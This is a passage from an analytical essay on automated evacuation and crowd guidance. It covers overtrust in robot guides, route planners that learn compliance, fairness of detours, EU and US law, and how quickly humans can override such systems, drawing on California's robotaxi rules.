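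In Nayyar and Wagner (2020), *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, 480 people had 40 seconds to escape from a simulated office. A robot had earlier led some of them in a figure of eight on the way to a meeting. During the evacuation, the robot either led participants to an exit or pointed them to another robot farther along the route. For half of the participants, a simulated crowd ran the opposite way.

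| Conditions | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | 12% | 3% |

The crowd reduced compliance more than the robot's mistake did. This could protect people from a faulty robot if the crowd knows a better way, but it would also hinder a planner who wants to send some people to a quieter exit. Wagner mentions another research group's physical test, in which only about 12 percent of evacuees followed the robot.

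It is unclear why the staged fire and the virtual tests produced different results. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger makes people more willing to hand responsibility to a robot, which is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The volunteers in the hallway saw smoke and one confident guide, while the maze players calmly chose whether they wanted help. People may be most likely to obey a faulty guide when they are frightened and alone and have little other information.

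The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that rescue robots must work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning." Perfection is unrealistic, and a warning may not be enough, since some volunteers followed the robot even after being told it had broken down. A system that loses its smoke sensors should stop giving directions, because people would probably still follow an arrow with a small warning light beside it.

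Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act with authority, because hesitant people need prompting. Authority would help when instructions are correct but would make wrong instructions more dangerous. High compliance in a drill is therefore a poor measure of success on its own. Building managers should also test how many people follow a visibly wrong instruction, such as an arrow toward a blocked corridor, and look for a design that widens the gap between compliance with correct instructions and compliance with wrong ones.

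### Learning compliance during the evacuation

Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, propose a planner that learns during the evacuation how many people follow its advice. In their model, each traveller either takes the recommended route or falls back on a usual one to the same destination. The probability of following the recommendation is

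$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 F + \beta_3 Q + \beta_4 C$$

$D$ is the extra travel time compared with the usual route, in units of 15 minutes. $F$ is how well people know the recommended route and $Q$ is how good recent advice has been, both on a scale from 0 to 1. $C$ measures congestion. The formula is a logistic function, which turns any score $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1.

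The planner has to estimate the five $\beta$ values. It starts with 3,000 guesses and, every 15 minutes, gives more weight to those that best predicted the routes people took. It learns only from people it directs off their usual route, because someone who follows a recommendation to take their usual route reveals nothing about compliance.

Bad advice lowers later compliance through $Q$, which the planner updates after each period:

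$$Q_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,Q_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,a$$

where $a$ is the share of recent recommendations that turned out no more than 5 percent slower than the usual route. In the simulations, the true score is $z = -0.2 - 2D + 1.1F + Q - 0.7C$, and $Q$ starts at 0.6. On an uncongested road that people know moderately well ($F = 0.5$), this gives:

| Recommendation | Share who follow |
|---|---|
| As fast as the usual route | 72% |
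| As fast, after 45 minutes of bad advice | 66% |
| 15 minutes slower than the usual route | 26% |

The simulated travellers are quite forgiving of past mistakes but very reluctant to take a detour. In the two-road town, where the plan needs 30 percent of drivers to take the longer road, that reluctance would be a bigger obstacle than past mistakes.

Guo and colleagues tested the planner on part of the Eastern Massachusetts highway network, with 74 junctions and 258 one-way links. Four groups of 1,053 travellers were waiting at the start, more arrived later, and each group had three possible routes. All the usual routes shared one link, where an incident could cut capacity to a fifth. The planner had three hours to get people out. It learned from simulated evacuations beforehand, using reinforcement learning, so that during an emergency it would only have to update its estimates and choose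 each route's share of travellers.

Each result is the total travel time in hours, plus a penalty of 5 hours for each traveller still on the road at the end and 20 hours for each who hadn't set out.

| Method | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Everyone takes the usual route | 27,020 |
| Equal shares on all routes | 7,981 |
| One plan, made at the start and never changed | 3,542 |
| Short-sighted planner that keeps learning | 3,529 |
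| Short-sighted planner that knows the true $\beta$ values | 3,505 |
| Guo and colleagues' planner | 3,318 |

The new planner beat the best short-sighted one by 5.3 percent and left 203 travellers on the road instead of 230. In a separate test, updating estimates along the way lowered costs by 2.8 to 3.3 percent. But the unchanging plan already achieved 99 percent of the saving over no guidance, so an emergency office with little money should probably make one good plan first.

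The large gain over the usual routes depends on the test network, where the usual route included a road that often jammed and the best bypass was less than 1 percent longer. The simulated travellers also chose routes using the same type of formula that the planner assumed, and the planner received their choices every 15 minutes. Real evacuees might follow neighbours, return for relatives or switch off location tracking. The method could misclassify their behaviour, for instance by treating a parent's trip to a school as distrust of the route.

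### What false alarms do to the next warning

False alarms could reduce compliance, just as bad advice lowers $Q$, but studies of real warnings disagree about the size of the effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States and estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. The areas may have differed in other ways the statistics didn't capture, but the pattern is consistent with people responding less to warnings they have learned to doubt.

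In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether people left. Hurricanes give people days to watch the forecast and judge for themselves, while a tornado may give them only minutes. If false alarms matter less when people have that time, they should do more harm in a fast fire than in a slow flood.

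The mistaken Los Angeles alert came a day after the period that Jiang and colleagues measured, so it can't explain why people stayed in the Palisades and Eaton zones. Its effect on later evacuations is unknown. Old alerts that kept arriving over the following days may have done more harm than the original mistake, because each one gave residents another reason to silence their phones.

Even a small loss of compliance can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive detector. Suppose a cautious system warns the public of 90 percent of dangerous fires and 80 percent of people respond, so that 72 percent of those at risk move. A more sensitive system catches 99 percent of the fires, but if its false alarms reduce the response to 70 percent, 69 percent of those at risk move. Alarms that reach only staff don't reduce the public's trust, so the software can alert staff on weaker evidence.

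## Who may be sent the slower way, and who is responsible?

A driver who trusts the guidance completely may still refuse a detour because they object to being the one who has to take it. In Pigou's example, one road always takes 60 minutes and the other slows as more drivers use it. Splitting the drivers evenly between the roads lowers the average trip from 60 minutes to 45, but half of them take 30 minutes and the other half take 60.

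The drivers on the slow road are no worse off than they would be without guidance, but they may complain that they made the quick trip possible for others and gained nothing themselves. On a daily commute, an app could make this fairer by swapping the two groups every morning, but most people evacuate too rarely to take turns.

### Unequal delays and unequal risks

If both roads are sure to stay open, the half of the drivers sent the slower way lose only time. If a fire might cut off the roads, an extra 30 minutes can raise their chance of dying, and nobody can make up for that later. The table compares three plans for 1,000 people, using invented risks.

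| Plan | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2% for everyone | 20 |
| Even split | 0.5% for 500 people, 2% for 500 | 12.5 |
| Lowest total | 0.5% for 800 people, 4% for 200 | 12 |

Defenders of the plan with the lowest total argue that every life counts the same and this plan loses the fewest. They add that even the 200 people at higher risk would have chosen it out of self-interest before they knew which road they would get. At that point, each person's risk would have been 1.2 percent under this plan, 1.25 percent under the even split and 2 percent without guidance.

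But people often do know, because routes depend on where they live. The 200 might all be neighbours at the far end of town, and the plan would double their risk to save half a life on average compared with the even split. If residents of the same streets were sent down the dangerous road in every fire, they could reasonably ask whether the planners valued them less.

If the software chose the 200 by lottery, each person would face the same 1.2 percent risk when the alarm sounded. But a lottery could separate a family travelling in two cars or send someone on crutches to the far exit. It could also make a household beside one road cross town to reach the other, which would take longer and perhaps lead to deaths.

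A compromise is to limit the risk that the plan may impose on anyone. For example, the plan might never expose a person to more risk than they would face without guidance. This limit permits the even split but rules out the split with the fewest expected deaths, which adds half an expected death per 1,000 people. That increase seems acceptable in return for a promise that planners can make to the people on every street. A limit that led to ten more deaths would be much harder to defend, so planners should estimate the additional deaths before they make the promise.

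### Capping the detour

Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, proposed a similar limit for ordinary traffic. Their software looks for the lowest total travel time but may use a route $P$ only if

$$\ell_P \le \varphi L$$

where $\ell_P$ is the route's "normal length", $L$ is the normal length of the shortest route between the same two places, and $\varphi$ is the tolerance. With $\varphi = 1.02$, no route may be more than 2 percent longer than the shortest. The normal length has to be a fixed number, such as the distance, the driving time on empty roads or the driving time in user equilibrium.

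In Pigou's example, the variable road takes no time when it is empty, so a cap based on empty roads forbids the 60-minute road. Everyone is then crowded onto the variable road, and their trips take 60 minutes again. A cap based on user equilibrium, where both roads take 60 minutes, permits both roads even at its tightest. The software then splits drivers evenly, and half of them still take twice as long as the rest.

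Jahn and colleagues tested the method on road maps and travel surveys from Berlin, among other networks. In the district of Neukölln, caps based on empty roads made total travel time worse than in user equilibrium unless they allowed detours of about 40 percent. Caps based on equilibrium times did much better:

| Neukölln | User equilibrium | 2% cap | System optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total travel time (model units) | 2,903 | 2,732 | 2,653 |
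| Drivers over 10% slower than the fastest on the same trip | almost none | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Drivers over 10% slower than in user equilibrium | almost none | 0.3% | 4.6% |

The capped plan achieved about two-thirds of the possible saving and left far fewer drivers with a large delay. A later theoretical study, *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints* (Schulz, 2006), also concluded that routing with a cap based on equilibrium times is efficient and fair.

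A 2 percent cap doesn't promise that nobody's trip will take more than 2 percent longer, because actual times depend on the traffic that the plan creates. In Friedrichshain, another part of Berlin, the slowest 1 percent of drivers under this cap took at least 65 percent longer than the fastest driver on the same trip. A planner who wants to make a promise about actual times has to cap those directly. In Pigou's example, that gives:

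| Longest trip allowed, compared with the fastest | Share sent the slow way | Time on the faster road | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 9% | 55 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 25% longer | 20% | 48 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 50% longer | 33% | 40 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 100% longer | 50% | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |

Allowing a 50 percent difference achieves almost nine-tenths of the possible saving. This trade-off varies across real networks, but the last few minutes cut from the average time may often be the most unfair.

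The method needs changes before it can be used for evacuations. Jahn and colleagues assume steady traffic and full compliance, and they compare only drivers who make the same trip. If a staged plan kept one neighbourhood at home for half an hour while another drove out, their measures would not include the wait. A fair evacuation plan should therefore count time from the alert and limit each person's exposure to danger as well as the length of their route.

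### May a system keep information back?

One way to keep drivers from undoing the even split is to withhold the fact that the other road is faster. As Toso and colleagues point out, several studies of drivers who are unsure about road conditions have found that telling them everything is often not the best strategy.

Suppose that in half of all emergencies, debris on the variable road adds 90 minutes to the trip, and only the guidance system detects it. If the system alerts everyone, all drivers take the variable road when it is clear and the fixed road when it isn't, so every trip takes 60 minutes. If it alerts no one, a quarter of drivers risk the variable road, and the average trip still takes 60 minutes.

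Now suppose the system sends each driver a recommendation without giving the reason. When there is debris on the variable road, it recommends the fixed road to everyone. When the variable road is clear, it still recommends the fixed road to half of the drivers, chosen at random.

| What drivers learn | Average when clear | Average with debris | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the road | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
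| Nothing | 48.75 minutes | 71.25 minutes | 60 minutes |
| A personal recommendation | 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 52.5 minutes |

Drivers have a good reason to obey. When a driver is told to take the fixed road, which takes 60 minutes, the odds are two to one that the other road has debris on it. That road takes 90 minutes with debris and 30 without, so it would take 70 minutes on average, 10 more than the fixed road.

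The obvious objection is that a driver sent the long way past a clear road never agreed to give up the half hour they could have saved. Supporters can reply that drivers could agree to the rule in advance, since it shortens the average trip and makes nobody's trip longer than it would be with full information. Unlike giving drivers a false travel time, the rule also works when everyone knows about it, because it is calculated on that assumption.

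The worry about lost trust is harder to answer. Drivers talk to one another, and someone whose sister has just driven down the clear road may ignore the next recommendation. The method also works only if the advice is usually right for the person who gets it. If debris blocked the variable road in only one emergency in five, a driver sent the long way would expect the variable road to take 50 minutes and would be better off disobeying. Drivers who are given no reason also can't check whether the instruction is right.

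A defensible rule would let the system recommend one road without listing the travel times on the others, as long as it doesn't invent a travel time or hide a known danger on the recommended road. If the longer road is also more dangerous, drivers should know, because otherwise they can't refuse a risk to their lives. An agency that uses such a rule should publish it before the fire season.

### People the route plan leaves out

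A plan can be fair to every app user and still fail people who don't have the app. BEACON, the evacuation app for people with limited English, shows how hard it is to include everyone. Its routing service supports 23 languages, and a language model translates the directions into others. But the app runs only on iPhones so far, though Kulkarni and colleagues plan an Android version. It also asks 12 yes-or-no questions about household needs such as children, mobility, medical care and transport. It uses the answers to make a personal checklist, which is useful but doesn't provide a ride for someone without a car.

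Planners who count only cars can overlook people who can't drive. The two-road town can evacuate its 1,200 cars in 38 minutes. If 60 other residents can't drive, and the town has two minibuses with ten passenger seats each that take ten minutes each way, the last passengers reach safety at minute 50, even with a clear lane and no time for boarding. Changing the drivers' routes couldn't shorten that, but a third minibus would get all 60 out by minute 30 and bring the town's clearance time back to 38 minutes.

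A detour is also harder for some people than for others. An extra 120 metres takes 100 seconds at 1.2 metres per second but five minutes at 0.4, a plausible speed for someone with a walking frame. A wheelchair user can't take a route with stairs. Any cap on detours should therefore be based on each person's speed and the paths they can manage, and a lottery should leave out people for whom the longer way would be dangerous.

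Guidance can harm people who never receive it. If an app sends most drivers to what used to be the quiet road, a driver without a phone may take that road out of habit and get stuck in the longest queue. Loudspeakers, signs and officers at junctions need to give the same directions as the app, and somebody still has to knock on doors to reach people who miss them.

### What the system learns about people

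Helping people with particular needs requires knowing who and where they are. BEACON's servers receive the user's location and store the household profile and summaries of past conversations. This information would help rescuers find someone who can't walk, but it would also help burglars find that person or identify streets that have just emptied. Immigrants are among the people such an app is meant to serve, but some may avoid it if they think the authorities could use it to find them.

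A city could install cameras to prevent crushes and later use them to follow individuals. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. They place counting people with thermal cameras outside the law's high-risk biometric category. They also exclude police software that follows a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by clothing colour and body outline, because it doesn't match faces or other biometric data. The city could therefore change how it uses the cameras without entering that category, though EU data protection law would still apply.

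The safest way to handle personal data is not to collect it. A camera can count people and discard the video, and a phone can download the closures and calculate its own route. Where an operator needs people's locations, a short deletion deadline and a legal ban on other uses would limit the damage. Investigators will need a record of the system's messages to people, but most of that record need not include names.

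### Who answers for a bad instruction?

After the false Los Angeles alert, the county, Genasys and the phone networks could each blame another. Whoever could have prevented a failure should be held responsible for it.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Public authority | evacuation zones, the goal of the plan, the decision to use the system | who gets the slower or riskier route, and closures it reports late |
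| Software vendor | the software and its tests | messages that differ from what staff entered, and known faults it didn't disclose |
| App company | routes shown on users' phones | routes through closures it has already received |
| Venue | exits, ticket numbers, stewards | admitting more people than its exits can handle |

The public authority should choose the system's goal, even if an engineer writes the formula for it. Choosing between minimising total deaths and protecting every street from extra risk is a political judgement, and voters can't remove a vendor. Blame for a bad plan also shouldn't fall on the last person who approves it. If a duty officer has ten seconds to approve a route plan for 3,000 households, the people who designed that procedure are more responsible for a bad plan than the officer.

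### How EU law classifies these systems

The AI Act allows high-risk systems but requires, among other things, that they perform accurately and that humans can oversee them. The table shows how the Commission classifies several kinds of software in its draft.

| Software | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency | yes |
| Recommends where to send wildfire crews | yes |
| Forecasts how a wildfire will spread, with no link to dispatch | no |
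| Adjusts traffic lights to live traffic | yes, if the operator is a designated critical entity |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing any controls | no |
| Detects an aggressive mood from the faces and voices of a concert crowd | yes, as emotion recognition |

A "critical entity" is an organisation that an EU country has formally identified as providing an essential service. Having a person approve each output doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. A system can be exempt if it only prepares information, for example by interpreting flood data in advance so a commander can decide where to place crews.

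Software that tells residents which road to take is harder to classify. The emergency category covers calls, dispatch and sorting patients. It would probably include a program that sends rescue buses, since the European Commission lists evacuation providers as possible emergency services. But directing private cars isn't dispatch. The closest example is a traffic control system that communicates with road users and gives some of them priority. The draft treats it as high-risk partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances. A navigation app that gave the same advice might fall outside that system's category because no designated road operator runs it.

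The guidelines are still a draft, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026. They also predate a change in the law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July. Its definition of a safety component excludes software used solely for convenience or efficiency but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A routing tool sold as a way to save time could therefore count as a safety component if a town relied on it to escape a fire.

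The same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems in service before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that buys dispatch software today may be able to run it for more than three years before it has to comply.

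### Liability in the United States

In the United States, someone injured by following bad evacuation advice may have trouble finding anyone to sue. California's Emergency Services Act protects state and local agencies from claims over discretionary decisions they make in carrying it out, which would normally include where to order an evacuation. Other states have their own versions. The federal government has a similar immunity for policy judgements, though not when its staff break a mandatory rule. Under the WARN Act of 2006, a phone carrier that meets the law's requirements isn't liable for harm from sending an emergency alert or failing to send one.

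App companies and software vendors don't have the same general immunity, but it's uncertain whether a claim against them would succeed. In Rosenberg v. Harwood, a Utah court ruled in 2011 that Google owed no legal duty to a pedestrian who was hit by a car after following Google's walking directions along a highway. Older cases about printed information reached different results. In 1981 a federal appeals court held a publisher liable for a misleading aviation chart, which it treated as a defective product. Ten years later the same court refused to hold a publisher liable for a guide that had led readers to eat poisonous mushrooms. It distinguished the guide from charts by comparing charts to a compass and the guide to a book about how to use one.

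A personal evacuation route is more like the chart than the book, because people follow it step by step and have little time to check it. This is only an analogy, and a court could still follow the reasoning in the Utah case. An agency that adopts a guidance system shouldn't leave injured residents to settle the question in court. With the vendor, it could set up a fund that compensates people without proof of fault, and it could publish an independent investigation of each serious failure.

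## What must people be able to override, and how quickly?

To prevent injuries, a person has to notice that an instruction is wrong or missing and issue the right one while people can still act on it. In a crowd that is getting denser, that may leave only a few minutes.

### A time budget for one gate

Take a fenced area of 400 square metres that holds 4 people per square metre, or 1,600 people. Every minute, 100 more people enter than leave. If staff want to close the gate before the density reaches 6 people per square metre, the time they have is

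$$t = \frac{A\,(\rho_{\text{limit}}-\rho_{\text{now}})}{q} = \frac{400 \times (6-4)}{100} = 8 \text{ minutes}$$

where $A$ is the area and $q$ is the net inflow per minute. The limit of 6 is a planning choice, since serious risk may begin at 4 or 5.

Suppose the software takes 1 minute to detect the build-up, an operator takes 2 minutes to confirm it on camera, radioing the steward takes 1 minute and closing the gate takes 3. The total is 7 minutes, which leaves 1 minute for a missed radio call or a second look. A 15 percent rise in the inflow would use up that spare minute.

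| Net inflow per minute | Time until 6 people per square metre | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 100 | 8 minutes | 1 minute |
| 115 | 7 minutes | none |
| 150 | 5 min 20 s | 1 min 40 s too late |
| 200 | 4 minutes | 3 minutes too late |

In the time available, one operator can confirm one alert. If four areas set off alerts in the same minute and the operator needs two minutes for each, their gates close at densities of 5.75, 6.25, 6.75 and 7.25. The last gate closes after the crowd has passed a density of about 7, at which it behaves almost like a fluid.

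Requiring approval for every action can take too long even at a single gate. Closing the gate may also mean opening a side exit, changing the signs, holding people back farther up the road and making an announcement. If each approval takes 30 seconds, those four extra actions take two minutes to approve, twice the time to spare. The operator could instead approve the whole set as one plan.

Setting the alarm at 3.5 people per square metre instead of 4 would gain two minutes, the same as letting the software close the gate without an operator's confirmation. Posting a steward at the gate beforehand might gain as much. Both options keep the human check, though the lower threshold would cause more false alarms and the steward would add a salary. More than half of the seven minutes is spent on the radio call and closing the gate, neither of which involves the operator's judgement.

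### Approval, supervision or limits set in advance

If a person must approve each instruction, the system can't issue it until they do. The typical failure is a backlog, as when Waymo's cars stood at dark junctions waiting for staff to confirm that they could go. A hurried operator may then clear the backlog by approving everything without reading it, so instructions are still somewhat delayed even though nobody is checking them.

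When a person supervises the software, it acts without waiting for approval, and the supervisor can stop it. This prevents a backlog of decisions. But the software also acts when the supervisor is on the phone, or has stopped checking after watching 200 correct decisions in a row.

A planner can also set limits before the event, so that nobody has to react quickly during it. For example, the software might be allowed to hold people at an outer gate for up to five minutes when the density passes 4, but never to close an exit. These limits may not be safe in a situation the planner didn't foresee. If a fire broke out behind the people waiting at the gate, the software could stay within its limits and still hold them there, which could kill them.

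A venue can use all three, depending on how much harm a mistaken action would do and how easily staff could undo it. A false alarm that holds the outer gate for five minutes delays about 500 people, which is tolerable if the approach has room for them, so the software could hold the gate at once, within a preset limit, while the operator checks the camera. An order to evacuate a full stadium could itself cause a crush, and staff can't take it back once people have heard it, so a person should approve it first. Shifting some people from one open exit to another falls in between, and supervision seems good enough there, provided the supervisor has little else to do.

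### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

All three arrangements depend on people noticing when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports or recommends without checking it properly. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. All of them could see the gauges, which were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to about 59 percent of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

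Steady reliability may make this worse. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to watch an automated system while doing two other tasks. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 percent when it varied. Volunteers who only had to watch the system caught nearly all of them, which supports giving a supervisor only one job.

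These were volunteers in a laboratory, and a trial in a real emergency control room found nearly the opposite problem. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran software on 169,049 emergency calls in Copenhagen. It flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests, and dispatchers saw an alert for a random half of those. They recognised 93.1 percent of the confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The software alone spotted arrests better than unaided dispatchers did, so the alerts may have helped little because dispatchers didn't rely on them.

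Only about one flagged call in eight was a confirmed cardiac arrest, so the dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts. The Paris police likewise acted on only a small share of their crowd-monitoring alerts. People's trust in a machine probably depends on how often they have seen it be right. An operator could easily trust the route planner too much and the crowd alarm too little in the same shift.

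An operator who notices a mistake also needs time to correct it. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports an experiment in which drivers in a simulator were asked to take back control of a self-driving car when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. They had the road in front of them, whereas an operator may first have to find the right camera and work out what the software has already told people. A planner should allow for the slowest operator, and 26 seconds is nearly half of the minute to spare at the gate.

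### California's rules for driverless cars

California has made several of these powers legal duties, though for driverless cars rather than for systems that guide people. The legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed regulations on 28 April 2026, and the emergency duties took effect on 1 July. The 30-second limit that a San Francisco supervisor compared with Waymo's 53-minute hold was therefore not yet in force during the December blackout.

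The table combines the law with the California DMV regulations for commercial fleets.

| Who acts | What they can order | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer or firefighter beside a car | stop the car, move it, or have the company move it | staff answer the car's voice link within 30 seconds |
| Dispatcher | the same, by telephone | staff pick up within 30 seconds |
| Any emergency response official | the whole fleet must leave or avoid an area | the company directs its fleet within 2 minutes |
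| DMV, in case of an imminent hazard | fewer cars, a smaller area, shorter hours or a person on board | at once, with a hearing within 21 days of a request |
| DMV, in most other cases | restrict, suspend or revoke the permit | after 30 days' notice |

The order to a whole fleet is called an emergency geofencing message. Under the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, the official can describe the place by address, intersection or coordinates and send the message by any commonly available means. The message must include a duration, which the official can extend. An agency that wants to use these messages notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the information the agency needs to begin.

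The two-minute limit applies only to the company's direction to its fleet and sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A company could comply fully while its cars sat in a jam inside the forbidden area for half an hour. The DMV had drafted a different definition of the area to avoid, but its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it aligned the wording with the statute after commenters objected to requirements that went beyond the law. Its press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is stricter in tone, stating that cars inside the area must leave, that no others may enter, and that violations may lead to restrictions or suspension.

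Two minutes would also be too slow for the crowded gate, where staff had only one minute to spare. In two minutes, another 200 people would enter and raise the density by half a person per square metre. A driverless car, by contrast, can usually wait two minutes outside a cordon without harming anyone. A deadline for overriding crowd guidance has to be based on how much time staff have at that location.

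The rule for emergencies doesn't require every car to have a manual override system, but if a car has one, the company must let police and firefighters use it and must train them. The voice link may also face a legal challenge. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, argues that such design requirements could conflict with federal authority over vehicle safety. A federal bill from July 2026, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would set nationwide standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

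Companies must now report immobilised cars, including how long each one stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. The last item matters because it would reveal a correlated failure. But the California State Assembly paper defines an immobilisation as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve or drive the car. Read literally, this would exclude nearly all of Waymo's long stops in the December blackout, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. Yet the paper uses that blackout as an example of immobilisation. Requiring companies to report every stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane would close the gap.

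A police officer can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but no set penalty follows. The DMV's power to order partial restrictions is more useful. In 2023, when Cruise's driverless cars were blocking emergency responders, the department could formally only suspend or revoke the company's permit. Officials instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. People hesitate to use an override that shuts everything down, so a guidance system also needs more limited ones, such as freezing a single route or zone.

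### The first five months

The first public test came three days after the emergency duties took effect, when Waymo's cars got stuck after the 4 July fireworks. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "reports indicated that public safety manual overrides did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). This account is second-hand and doesn't include an explanation or a count of failed attempts. Waymo replied that its cars had handled other big events well, but it didn't address the overrides.

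Neither the published excerpts of Lurie's letter nor Waymo's reply mentions an emergency geofencing message, so it is unclear whether anyone tried to send one. An agency that gave notice on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August for the details it needed, so emergency powers that require registration are of little use to a city that starts registering during the emergency.

Firefighters can report a blocked road by scanning a code on the car with a phone, but this also works only some of the time. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department described fire engines nose to nose with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped. The department had 31 internal reports of incidents with driverless cars, which probably shows a recurring problem, but judging how common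 it is would require the total number of emergency trips.

The clearest use of a geofence since then was planned in advance. For Fleet Week in October, San Francisco kept Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, out of the Presidio, the Embarcadero and much of the Marina District. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that the city had never done this for Fleet Week, although it is common at other large events. A ban agreed beforehand works without anyone having to answer a phone within 30 seconds, but it stops useful trips along with harmful ones. Smith, the legal scholar, told ABC7 that hospital staff and night workers still need to get through.

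On 17 November, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", after what the company called recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The regulations reserve this term for cases where waiting for an investigation to finish would carry a substantial likelihood of severe injury. Waymo had itself suspended freeway trips in May because of trouble in construction zones (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). The regulator can evidently act before it has all the facts, but the six-month gap suggests that this power is suited to stopping a pattern of failures and is too slow to help during a single night.

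### What an override of crowd guidance needs

A single order has to reach the whole system. A geofencing message could replace many of the calls that San Francisco's dispatchers made during the blackout, but each message goes to one company, so a city with two robotaxi fleets has to send two. A town that directs residents by phone alerts, apps, road signs and loudspeakers needs one order that changes all of them, or drivers will see one route on the phone and another on the sign. Each instruction should carry a serial number so that a newer one replaces it, and an expiry time so that it disappears even if a device misses the correction.

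Cancelling an instruction given to people is rarely enough. Even when the cancellation is quick, as with the false Los Angeles alert, many people have already read the message. Some may already be walking along a bad route, so the cancellation should also tell them what to do now.

Everyone also needs to know who may give the order. California's definition of an emergency response official is open-ended and includes dispatchers, police officers and first responders. Letting so many people give orders makes sense for keeping cars out of a street, where speed matters and a mistake does limited harm. The authority to redirect a whole town should belong to one named role on each shift, with a deputy. A sensible rule would let any steward or officer pause an instruction in their own area, but let only the incident commander replace the plan. The public needs a way to reach these people too. Barmann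 reports that in May, a passenger sat in a stationary Waymo for about ten minutes while two men smashed its windshield, and he couldn't get customer service to move the car.

The statute has no rule for conflicting orders from officials. Suppose a fire captain closes road A in the two-road town while a police sergeant closes road B. If the software always follows the stricter order, both roads close and 1,200 cars have no way out. If it follows the latest order, it may reopen road A toward the fire, and two officials who keep correcting each other could send the traffic back and forth. A better rule would let any official close a road at once and have the software check whether the closures together leave anyone without an exit. If they do, the software should immediately alert the incident commander and show which orders conflict.

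Anyone who can forge an override can misdirect the crowd. California requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defence against "false vehicle control commands", but the statute doesn't specify how to check who is sending a geofencing message. Companies can arrange a check when they set up the channel with an agency, for instance by registering telephone numbers and calling back. A digital signature is faster. The sender's device computes a code from the order and a secret key, and the receiving system rejects the order if the code doesn't match. The order should include the time and a serial number so that an attacker can't record a genuine order and resend it later.

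Strict checks can also lock out authorized officers who forget passwords or lose devices. Checks should be stricter when a false order could do more damage. A request to keep cars off one block might need only a registered phone. An order to send 3,000 households down a different road should need a signature and a second official, who can read the order while the first is still on the line.

The operator should see the reason for each instruction next to the button that stops it. A message such as "Gate C: 4 people per square metre, 100 more each minute, 8 minutes to the limit", shown beside the live picture, could considerably shorten the two-minute confirmation. It won't guarantee a real check, since the students in Skitka and colleagues' study often followed the aid even with the correct gauges in view. Asking the operator to enter the density they see before the software shows its own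 estimate might help, though it would take a few seconds.

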